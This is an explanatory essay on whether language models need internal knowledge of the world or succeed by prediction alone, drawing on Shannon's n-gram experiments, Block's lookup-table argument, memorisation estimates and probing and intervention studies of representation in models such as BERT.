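# Do language models need internal knowledge to perform cognitive tasks, or is prediction enough?

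## How language models predict text and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the models on an enormous amount of writing, solely to make these estimates more accurate. Yet the finished systems hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming.

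Researchers disagree about what explains this. Some argue that a program can do very well by learning patterns in what people tend to write, without any internal knowledge of the things they write about. Others argue that such text is too hard to predict without that knowledge, so a program that predicts it well must have acquired some. Both sides rely on claims about how the models work, and many of those claims are imprecise.

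### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a model can process a text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, whose size 0xkato (2026), in *How LLMs Actually Work*, puts at tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. The model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary:

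P(next token | text so far)

The bar means "given", and the probabilities add up to 1. Computing these probabilities is called next-token prediction. After "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner, a good model puts most of the probability on "be" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens.

Training needs a measure of how good each prediction was. The usual one is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text:

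loss = −ln P(actual next token | text so far)

If the next token is "be" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 on every token. Developers average these losses over many tokens, and researchers call the average the model's loss.

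Because the penalty for misplaced confidence is so large, a model has the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose one text in ten ends the line with "bee" as a joke, and the rest end it with "be". A model that gives "be" 0.9 and "bee" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47. The formula doesn't take into account whether a continuation is true, so where most writers repeat a mistake, a model that expects the mistake gets a lower loss than one that expects the correct answer.

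A model that predicts each next token well is also a good model of long passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the losses on those tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the passage's probability. Some tokens can be predicted from the previous two or three words, but the loss also includes tokens that depend on a name that appeared many pages earlier or on the result of a sum.

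To generate text, the system runs the model, picks a token (either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the preceding text in the training data, whereas during generation the preceding text includes the model's own earlier output, including any errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes these two senses of "next-token prediction" because a weakness in one is not necessarily a weakness in the other.

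### From text to internal activity

A neural network computes the probabilities from the tokens using a very large number of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most current language models use a design called the transformer.

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage, "it" gets the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, with more from the relevant ones. In models that generate text, this information comes only from earlier tokens. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to the vector for "it". A second step in the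 layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the end of the text into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Anything like knowledge could be in the model's weights, which stay the same once training is over, or in its internal activity, the vectors in the layers, which are new for every text. Nobody writes either by hand. After each batch of training text, an optimisation algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. So although engineers know a model's wiring and arithmetic exactly, they have to find out by experiment what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, if anything.

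### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and broadest stage. *The Mathematics of Teaching Machines to Think*, a physicist's guide to the subject, puts the scale of pretraining at roughly ten trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else.

Kelsey Piper showed what this means in practice in an article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper gave the words "who was the president in 1880" to the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Instead of naming Rutherford Hayes, it treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as Piper admits, which partly explains the nonsense. The failure to answer at all is more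 informative, because in ordinary writing a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on selected examples of requests with good responses, then on ratings of its own responses by people or other programs, and increasingly on problems with answers that a computer can check. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that training on selected examples still uses next-token prediction on a fixed body of text. The ratings and checkable problems are used in reinforcement learning, which has a different objective and trains the model on text it has produced itself.

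McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares two chess programs. The first predicts the move a grandmaster would probably make. The second picks the move with the best chance of winning, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but only the first forecasts anyone's behaviour. Similarly, pretraining makes a token more probable because it came next in the training text, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes a token more probable because attempts containing it reached the right answer.

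This second kind of training was once a small final step and is now a large part of the work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, after which the leading developers shifted towards reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its coding model took more computing power than pretraining the base model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all shared one base model, and so attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone. The training data has also changed, and no longer consists only of text that people wrote. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists text generated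 by other models among the sources.

One reader disagreed with Piper in a comment under the article, arguing that a model is still a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information in the system comes from the base model. The last point has some merit. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on post-training, still compares training to a cake, with prediction on internet text as the bulk and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, though it allows that reinforcement learning may now use too much computing power for that comparison. A long attempt at a problem may receive only a single number as its reward, so the computing power used in a stage is a poor guide to how much the model learns there.

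The first point is true only of the form of the output. A post-trained model still produces a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, those probabilities are forecasts of recorded text, which shows how good they were. After reinforcement learning, there may be no recorded text to compare them with. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes a base model's training fairly well, but not the training of the assistants that people use. Better training targets don't prove that models need internal knowledge, though, because a system can become very good at earning rewards through shortcuts.

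### The redescription fallacy

People often argue that because developers trained a language model to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They say people who argue this way overlook post-training and mistake the training objective for a complete description of what the model does.

Only the second mistake matters much for the dispute about knowledge, because it would still be a mistake even if post-training did not exist. An objective specifies which outputs score well, but not how a network produces them. A network could reach the same low loss on the text "37 + 58 =" by having stored that particular sum or by carrying out the addition.

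Millière and Buckner (2024) had earlier applied the same diagnosis more broadly, to "it's just statistics" and "it's just linear algebra", in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They allowed that such an argument could succeed if somebody also showed that a system fitting the description cannot have the capacity in question. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also challenge the reduction by asking why it should stop at tokens. At a lower level the model only multiplies numbers, yet nobody thinks "number cruncher" fully describes it. They also imagine two models, one trained on baseball questions and one on baking questions. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first answers questions about pitching records well and questions about eggs badly.

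Their other argument concerns function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started selling and improving it as one. They consider WD-40 still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated it for that purpose. They liken language models to Play-Doh because post-training optimises the models for new jobs such as answering questions. This is a reasonable argument about what the models are for, but it is weaker as an argument about how they work, since Play-Doh was still much the same dough after it became a toy.

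Scott Alexander gave the best-known recent version of the argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He argues that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuses the process that built the mechanism with the mechanism itself. Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum is doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction. Alexander draws a closer parallel with predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input.

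The analogy answers the fallacy, and would do so even if predictive coding turned out to be wrong about brains, but it can't establish what a language model has inside. Alexander says that a model's inner workings probably look like a "world-model", an internal picture of how things are, but the analogy gives no reason to expect that rather than a huge stock of verbal habits. Selection for one result can produce sophisticated or crude mechanisms, depending on which were available and good enough.

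Millière and Buckner point out that the training objective and data plausibly limit what a model can learn, and that mathematicians have proved bounds on what transformers can compute under various constraints. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* presents a planning problem on which a next-token predictor can fail even after training on many examples of it. These arguments avoid the redescription fallacy because they demonstrate a limit instead of assuming one.

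### Competence and performance

The opposite inference, from impressive output to internal knowledge, is no safer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. It answers well without working anything out. Language models differ from this machine because, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A milder worry remains, that a model might do well on cases that resemble its training examples and fail on those that don't. The training data is so large that many cases resemble something in it.

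Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone or something does on a particular test. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for human language in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. Performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence.

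A test score can overstate a model's ability. The test questions, or close copies, may have been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The model may also be using a simple rule that happens to give the right answers. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" must continue with "are", not "is". A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong but most English sentences right, so a test without sentences like this one would miss the flaw.

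A model may also have the relevant capacity and still fail because the question makes some unrelated demand, much as a child who can count may be confused by the wording of an exercise. A silly mistake therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the capacity. Firestone addresses this problem of distinguishing failures that reflect a deep difference between people and machines from superficial ones. Researchers can make progress on it by testing models with new, carefully controlled material and by examining the internal activity that produces the answers.

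The dispute about prediction and knowledge involves three questions, and much of the confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another. The first is whether a system could perform cognitive tasks by predicting what people tend to write, with no internal knowledge of the subject matter. The second is whether existing language models use such knowledge. They might use it even if a system could do without it, just as a pocket calculator adds even though a printed table could supply the same sums. The third is whether carrying and using information about the world would amount to understanding it, which is partly a question about what "understanding" means and partly one about minds.

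## Prediction from recorded text alone

A program can predict text using only a record of earlier text. It finds where the same words occurred in the record and predicts that whatever followed them will follow again. This is simple behavioural prediction, which relies only on which strings have followed which and uses no internal state that represents the subject matter. It is the most basic version of the idea that prediction is enough. People have built such programs and measured how well they do.

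### Shannon's experiments

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built predictors of this kind by hand. His *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) contains a series of imitations of English. In the simplest, every letter is equally likely. In the next, each letter appears as often as it does in English, and in later ones each letter depends on the one or two before it. Instead of using frequency tables for these later ones, Shannon opened a book at random and copied a letter, turned to another page and read until he found that letter again, then copied the letter after it, and so on.

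When Shannon chose each letter based on the two before it, he got strings like "PONDENOME OF DEMONSTURES OF THE REPTAGIN". Choosing each word based on the one before it gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noticed that the samples tended to resemble English over about twice the distance that the statistics covered. He stopped there because going further would have taken enormous labour.

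Three years later, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used entropy to measure how much each extra letter of context helps predict the next letter. Entropy is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach with that context, though Shannon used base-2 logarithms and so measured it in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy is 4.70 bits per letter if all 26 letters are equally likely, 4.14 if the predictor uses letter frequencies, 3.56 if it also uses the previous letter, and about 3.3 if it uses the previous two.

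Shannon had no frequency tables for longer contexts, so he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. With the previous 100 letters in view, a guesser got 80 out of 100 letters right on the first try. From results like these, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, so much of the predictability of English depends on letters further back than the last two or three.

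He attributed the guessers' success to an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of the language, including its idioms, clichés and grammar. But someone who guesses that a reading lamp is "on the desk" also knows where people keep lamps, and the experiment cannot separate the two kinds of knowledge.

### How an n-gram model works

Researchers now call Shannon's kind of predictor an n-gram model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The model predicts the last token from the n − 1 before it, by counting:

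P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

Suppose the entire record is "The cat sat on the mat. The dog sat on the rug. The cat chased the dog." Ignoring capitals, some of the predictions are:

| Context | What followed it in the record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat (2), dog (2), mat (1), rug (1) | cat 0.33, dog 0.33, mat 0.17, rug 0.17 |
| on the | mat (1), rug (1) | mat 0.5, rug 0.5 |
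| dog sat on the | rug (1) | rug 1 |
| fox sat on the | nothing | none |

Longer contexts give sharper predictions from fewer examples. After "dog sat on the", the model gives "rug" all the probability based on one sentence, and after "fox sat on the" it has no examples to use. The usual remedy for a missing context is backoff, which drops the earliest token and tries again. Here the model would fall back on "sat on the" and split its probability between "mat" and "rug". Giving one token all the probability is also a problem. If the text later contains "dog sat on the sofa", "sofa" has a probability of zero and the loss for that token is infinite. Practical n-gram models therefore reserve a little probability for continuations that were not in their training text.

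Even this tiny model can write sentences that aren't in the record. With two tokens of context, it can produce "The cat sat on the rug". It can also produce "The cat chased the dog sat on the rug", since every run of three tokens in that sentence occurs somewhere in the record. A short-context model can't reliably produce new text that is coherent.

Noam Chomsky made a related complaint in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Millière and Buckner recount his point that a statistical model could rate this sentence as remote from English as the same words in reverse, although only the original order is grammatical. A count of whole sentences in recorded text would have been zero for both.

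### A table of every conversation

Shannon pointed out that a list could replace the person in his guessing game. Somebody would record the person's guess after every possible sequence of N letters, and a machine would look up the guesses. Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy applied a similar idea to conversation in 1956. Ned Block's lookup machine made the idea famous.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up stored exchanges. Two people could type only finitely many exchanges in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds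 an exchange that matches the whole conversation so far and types its fourth sentence.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. He argued that the machine has this capacity but no intelligence, so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on how the system produces it. He claimed only that some processes rule intelligence out, and allowed that Martians with a psychology quite different from ours could be intelligent.

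One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which people ordinarily apply on the basis of behaviour. He answers with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns the trick stops crediting Jones with genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends partly on where a performance comes from. This seems right to me when the performance is copied from someone else, though it leaves open how much else about a process matters. Block admits that he cannot spell out the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks.

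Others objected that no such machine could exist. Block's own rough estimate is that it would have to store 10^1500 exchanges, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Artificial intelligence researchers might then amend the definition, so that intelligence means responding sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks they would then have accepted his point, since the new condition is about what goes on inside the machine.

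That reply works as a point about definitions, but it gives no reason to think that a real language model resembles the toaster, because a real model has to fit on existing hardware.

### Why nobody can build the table

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of only 20 tokens, about a sentence. The number of possible strings is

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At most one 20-token string starts at each token, so the corpus contains no more than 1.5 × 10^13 distinct 20-token strings. That is about one in 6 × 10^80 of the possible strings.

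This comparison is a little unfair because nearly all the possible strings are gibberish. Shannon's estimates allow a better one. Twenty tokens are roughly 80 characters of English. At one bit per character, there are about 2^80, or 1.2 × 10^24, plausible strings of that length, which is 80 billion times as many as the corpus could hold. Even at Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits, there are nearly twenty times as many as it could hold. Doubling the length to 40 tokens squares the number of plausible strings.

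A model trained on the whole corpus will keep encountering contexts that the corpus doesn't contain, often within a sentence or two. A lookup table of the exact contexts in the corpus has no entry for them.

### How far the record goes

A table of only the strings that did occur is much smaller, though still large. Storing a count of every 5-gram in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids storing these counts by sorting every position in the text according to what follows it, like the entries in a dictionary, so a program can find and count any string in milliseconds. Its index covered 5 trillion tokens, making it the largest n-gram model built up to then. The model also doesn't need n to be chosen in advance, because it finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the indexed text and counts which tokens came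 next.

The test of the model's accuracy used 360 billion tokens of recorded text, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. The model gave more than half its probability to the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When at least 15 tokens of context matched the recorded text, the figure rose above 75%. Matches that long were uncommon, and the median match was six tokens.

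That is impressive for a program that only counts, but next-token accuracy overstates its ability because many tokens just finish a word or phrase that has already begun. Liu and colleagues found that their model was good at predicting these tokens, such as the later pieces of "hippopotamus" or the end of "Trinity College", but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which is usually the part that requires the fact. They did not compute a loss for the model alone, because a single token assigned zero probability would have made it infinite.

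Mixing the counting model's predictions with those of neural networks helped even GPT-J, which was trained on the same collection of text. Its average loss on new documents fell from 1.87 to 1.77. If GPT-J had already stored the collection in a form it could search, consulting the original would have added little. The mixture was much less promising for generating text. In preliminary experiments, the counting model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress.

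A transformer may rely on the same counts and only combine them better. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, examined how closely such rules can match a transformer's predictions, mostly using a small model trained on simple children's stories. Each rule keeps some tokens of the context, ignores others and treats others as wildcards. For example, a rule that treats "tired" as a wildcard in "the tired dog" counts what followed "the", any word and then "dog". Seven tokens of context yield 378 rules. For every prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token.

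| Tokens of context | Best of all the rules | Backoff alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raised the best figure to 79%, and a larger model trained on Wikipedia reached 68%. Nguyen also found that the transformer's predictions moved away from the short-context rules and closer to the long-context ones as training went on.

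These percentages are easy to overinterpret because Nguyen chose the rule for each token after seeing the transformer's answer, and some of the hundreds of candidates will agree by luck. He calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit. Backoff, which does fix the choice in advance, agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time and gained very little from the last few tokens. Predicting well must depend largely on selecting the right rule, which the study doesn't explain. Nguyen also doubts that token-level rules could explain how leading models write a long rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

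Some evidence also suggests that transformers are not particularly good at counting. In principle a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learned arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less well than ordinary counting methods did. A network that was really an n-gram table should have learned them easily.

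### How much models memorise

A model might still store a large part of its training text in its weights. This is hard to measure because a model can produce a string, such as the answer to a sum, without having stored it. Morris and colleagues therefore define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that someone with access to the model could encode the passage in fewer bits than they could with a good general model of such text.

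Researchers trained small transformers on random strings of tokens to find the most that a network can store. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting them comes from storage. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

At that rate, the model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. By Shannon's estimate, a token of English carries around 4 bits, so the weights could hold roughly 1/2,000 of the text.

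The calculation extrapolates from networks of at most 20 million weights, and the rate depends on the set-up. A follow-up, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), also found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but at only about 0.8 bits per weight when the networks had to memorise random labels. Both figures measure what networks stored after training, so neither is a hard limit. The hard limit is the size of the weights, usually 16 bits each. Even if every bit were used only for storage, the model would hold less than 1/400 of the text.

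Morris and colleagues then switched to real text with all duplicates removed. They gave models the first 32 tokens of 64-token training passages and checked whether the models reproduced the rest. Models trained on very little text always did. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost exactly the same as for passages the models had never seen. By then, the models were completing passages correctly because they had learned general patterns in such text, not because they had seen those passages in training.

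Ordinary training data is less clean, because popular passages appear in it many times. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some sequences word for word, although they also write new text. Liu and colleagues' index gives a sense of how much models copy. When they had Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, continue documents with the usual element of randomness, the output matched recorded text over stretches about as long as human writing does. The matches were longer when the models always chose the most probable token, and slightly longer for bigger models.

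### Interpolation and bags of tricks

None of this requires a language model to know anything about cats or lamps, since the three-sentence n-gram model also wrote new sentences. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but holds that they do it by interpolation. A system interpolates when it handles a case similar to many of its training examples, and extrapolates when few or none of them are similar. A network trained on thousands of two-digit sums interpolates when it answers a two-digit sum it has not seen. It has to extrapolate to answer a thirty-digit sum if it has never seen one longer than ten digits.

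Millière and Buckner point out, in the sceptic's favour, that superficial changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. They also describe an experiment that supports the other side. Researchers trained models only on text in which each verb stood right next to its subject, then tested them on sentences with many words between the two. The models still made the verb agree with its subject. A model relying on a record of adjacent words would have tended to match the verb to the nearest noun, so at least in this case the models went beyond what the recorded text alone supported.

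Whether interpolating between similar cases is shallow depends on what "similar" means. Two questions can share almost every word and need different methods, or share no words and need the same one. A model that groups cases by wording is close to an n-gram model with wildcards. But if a model groups them by what they are about, or by the method that solves them, calling the process interpolation doesn't show that it is shallow, because the term doesn't specify what the model has learned to compare.

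The other surviving possibility is an enormous collection of heuristics, local rules that usually give the right answer without following the structure of the problem. Block anticipated this too. His original machine never makes a mistake, whereas people misread things, get bored and wander off the point. He suggested that a machine might match a person by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program had about 200 lines of code and worked largely by spotting keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It fooled people in short conversations but rarely fooled anyone determined to test it.

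A large language model has room for far more tricks. The 3.6 gigabytes that cannot store 15 trillion tokens could hold several thousand novels or a very long list of rules. One rule might make a verb agree with the nearest noun, and another might override it after "the keys to the". With enough exceptions, these rules could give the right answer nearly all the time, and ordinary test questions might never reveal that the model relies on them.

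The sizes of the record and the weights together rule out literal lookup, but not interpolation or heuristics. They also don't settle whether a model that interpolates or uses heuristics is still predicting from recorded strings alone. A rule that responds to the words "the keys to the" uses only strings, but a rule that responds to an internal state tracking whether the subject is plural, whatever the words, uses something more.

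## What it takes for a prediction to use internal knowledge

A system uses internal knowledge to make predictions when some of its internal states represent what the text is about and its predictions depend on those states. A simple example is a rule that responds to an internal state tracking whether a sentence's subject is plural. This is a loose sense of "knowledge", and philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief would require more. The loose sense is useful because researchers can test for it, provided they can say what makes an internal state represent something.

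### Three programs that add

Imagine three programs that complete texts such as "37 + 58 =" for any two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The table program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums and looks up the one it needs.

The heuristic program combines two rules. The first finds the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers, so for 37 + 58, 7 and 8 give 5. The second estimates the answer by rounding each number to the nearest 5 and adding, which gives 35 + 60 = 95. The program then picks the number ending in the right digit that is closest to the estimate, here 95.

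The carrying program adds column by column, as children learn to do at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5 and stores a carry of 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carry to get 9.

All three programs get all 10,000 sums right, so we couldn't tell the programs apart by testing them on these sums. The heuristic program never fails because rounding changes each number by at most 2, so its estimate is within 4 of the right answer, and the nearest wrong answers with the same last digit are 10 away.

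*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the same point with the example of a driver who picks up the children from school by a route she has never taken. She might be using a map, or she might be turning right every time, which happens to work in that town.

The programs differ on 347 + 285. The table program has no entry for this sum. The carrying program repeats its procedure for one more column and gets the right answer, 632. If the heuristic program rounds three-digit numbers to the nearest 50, it estimates 350 + 300 = 650 and answers 652. It also fails on some three-digit sums that need no carrying, such as 412 + 331, where it answers 753 instead of 743.

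These particular programs fail on longer sums, but a table with a million entries would answer those sums correctly, and so would a heuristic program with finer rounding. Researchers often can't be sure which cases are unfamiliar to a language model, so they also need to examine how it computes its answers.

### When an internal state represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activity a "representation" if it correlates with something in the input. Philosophers usually require more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions: an internal state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. The state must also be capable of being wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns these three requirements into tests for language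 models.

Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In two-digit sums, 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry, so the uncertainty about whether there is a carry is 0.99 bits. Knowing the carrying program's stored carry removes all of that uncertainty. A state that contained no information about the carry could not help the program respond to it.

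A state of a system represents something only if the information it carries about that thing is used. Without this condition, almost every state of every system would represent countless things. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory as well as about the streets. A driver uses the map only to find streets, so for the driver it represents the streets and not the ink.

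It is less obvious why a representation must be capable of error. The usual example is a frog. Flies trigger a state in the frog's nervous system that makes it snap, but bees sometimes trigger the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. By the same reasoning, no system could ever misrepresent anything. Even an addition program that lost a carry would be representing something correctly, because its state would stand for "no carry, or a lost one".

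Philosophers usually respond by appealing to function. Natural selection preserved the frog's internal state because it responded to flies, which fed the frog's ancestors, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the state's function could also be described as detecting small, dark, moving things, and then responding to a bee would not be an error.

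Training plays the role of natural selection in a neural network by favouring internal states that help to lower the loss. A state that tracks grammatical number helps to predict verbs, so it plausibly has the function of tracking number, and it is wrong if it takes the value "plural" for a singular subject. It is harder to show that a state has the function of tracking facts about the world, because pretraining rewards agreement with the text whether or not the text is true. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that post-training can give states this function, since it rewards answers for being accurate. If that is right, whether a state represents the world or only what people write about it depends partly on post-training.

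Mutual information measures a pattern over many cases, so a state can carry information about something and still sometimes be wrong about it. For example, a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off because of burnt toast still carries information about fires. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true.

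Yetman does not include the possibility of error in his list of conditions. He describes a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, which still works for a driver who stays on the highways. He also describes a perfect map that leads to failure because it is used the wrong way round. He is right that a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds, but both maps are still capable of being wrong. His examples give reason not to blame every failure on a false representation, but they don't undermine the requirement that error be possible.

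He does require that the state support robust behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances. This requirement helps distinguish the table program from the carrying program. The table's entry for "37 + 58 =" carries information, the program uses it, and a misprint would make it wrong. But the entry works only for that exact text, and "58 + 37 =" has a separate entry. The carrying program stores the same carry for 37 + 58, 19 + 4 and 2,005 + 6.

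By this standard, the heuristic program has representations too, of the answer's last digit and approximate size but not of the carry. A system can therefore use heuristics and internal knowledge at the same time, and researchers have to ask which facts it represents.

Researchers also have to check which inputs leave a state inactive. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A pattern for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to these inputs. Anthropic's researchers ruled out these alternatives by checking that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the pattern's strongest activity.

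### What a probe can and cannot show

Millière and Buckner apply the conditions to subject-verb agreement. They hypothesize that a language model represents whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

To test for information, researchers run the model on many sentences and record its internal activity at one layer. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from this activity whether each subject is singular or plural, and test it on new sentences. Harding points out that the probe's average loss sets a minimum for the information in the activity:

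information about number ≥ H(number) − probe's loss

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(number) is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts number with a loss of 0.1 bits, the activity carries at least 0.9 bits of information about number.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. At every layer, their probes could use the activity for nouns and visible verbs to identify singular or plural with almost no uncertainty.

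A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the heuristic adder, whose last-digit rule receives two digits, such as 7 and 8. The probe could learn to report a carry whenever the digits total 10 or more, and it would always be right, even though the program never computes a carry. Researchers keep probes simple to prevent them from computing the answer themselves, but even a very simple probe can compare a total with a threshold.

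A probe may also detect something that accompanies the fact rather than the fact itself. Yetman recounts an experiment in which probes distinguished true statements from false ones using the internal activity of LLaMA, a Meta model. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably detected some other feature of the original sentences. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot decode.

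### Changing the internal state

To test for use, researchers intervene on the state and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the carrying program, changing the stored carry from 1 to 0 during 37 + 58 changes the answer from 95 to 85, as losing a carry should. In the heuristic program, a researcher who trusted the probe might change the last digits from 7 and 8 to 7 and 1, so that the probe no longer reports a carry. The answer becomes 98 instead of the 85 that removing a carry would give, because the estimate is still 95 and the last digit is now 8.

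To test whether a model uses information about number to make verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher removes that information and checks whether the verbs stop agreeing. When Lasri and colleagues did this to BERT, the more information they removed, the worse agreement got. They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Agreement suffered when they erased the noun encoding from the noun's activity, but not when they erased the verb encoding from it. Erasing number at the noun affected agreement only up to the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, and erasing it at the verb's position affected agreement only after the ninth, as one would expect if the information passes from the noun to the verb partway through the network.

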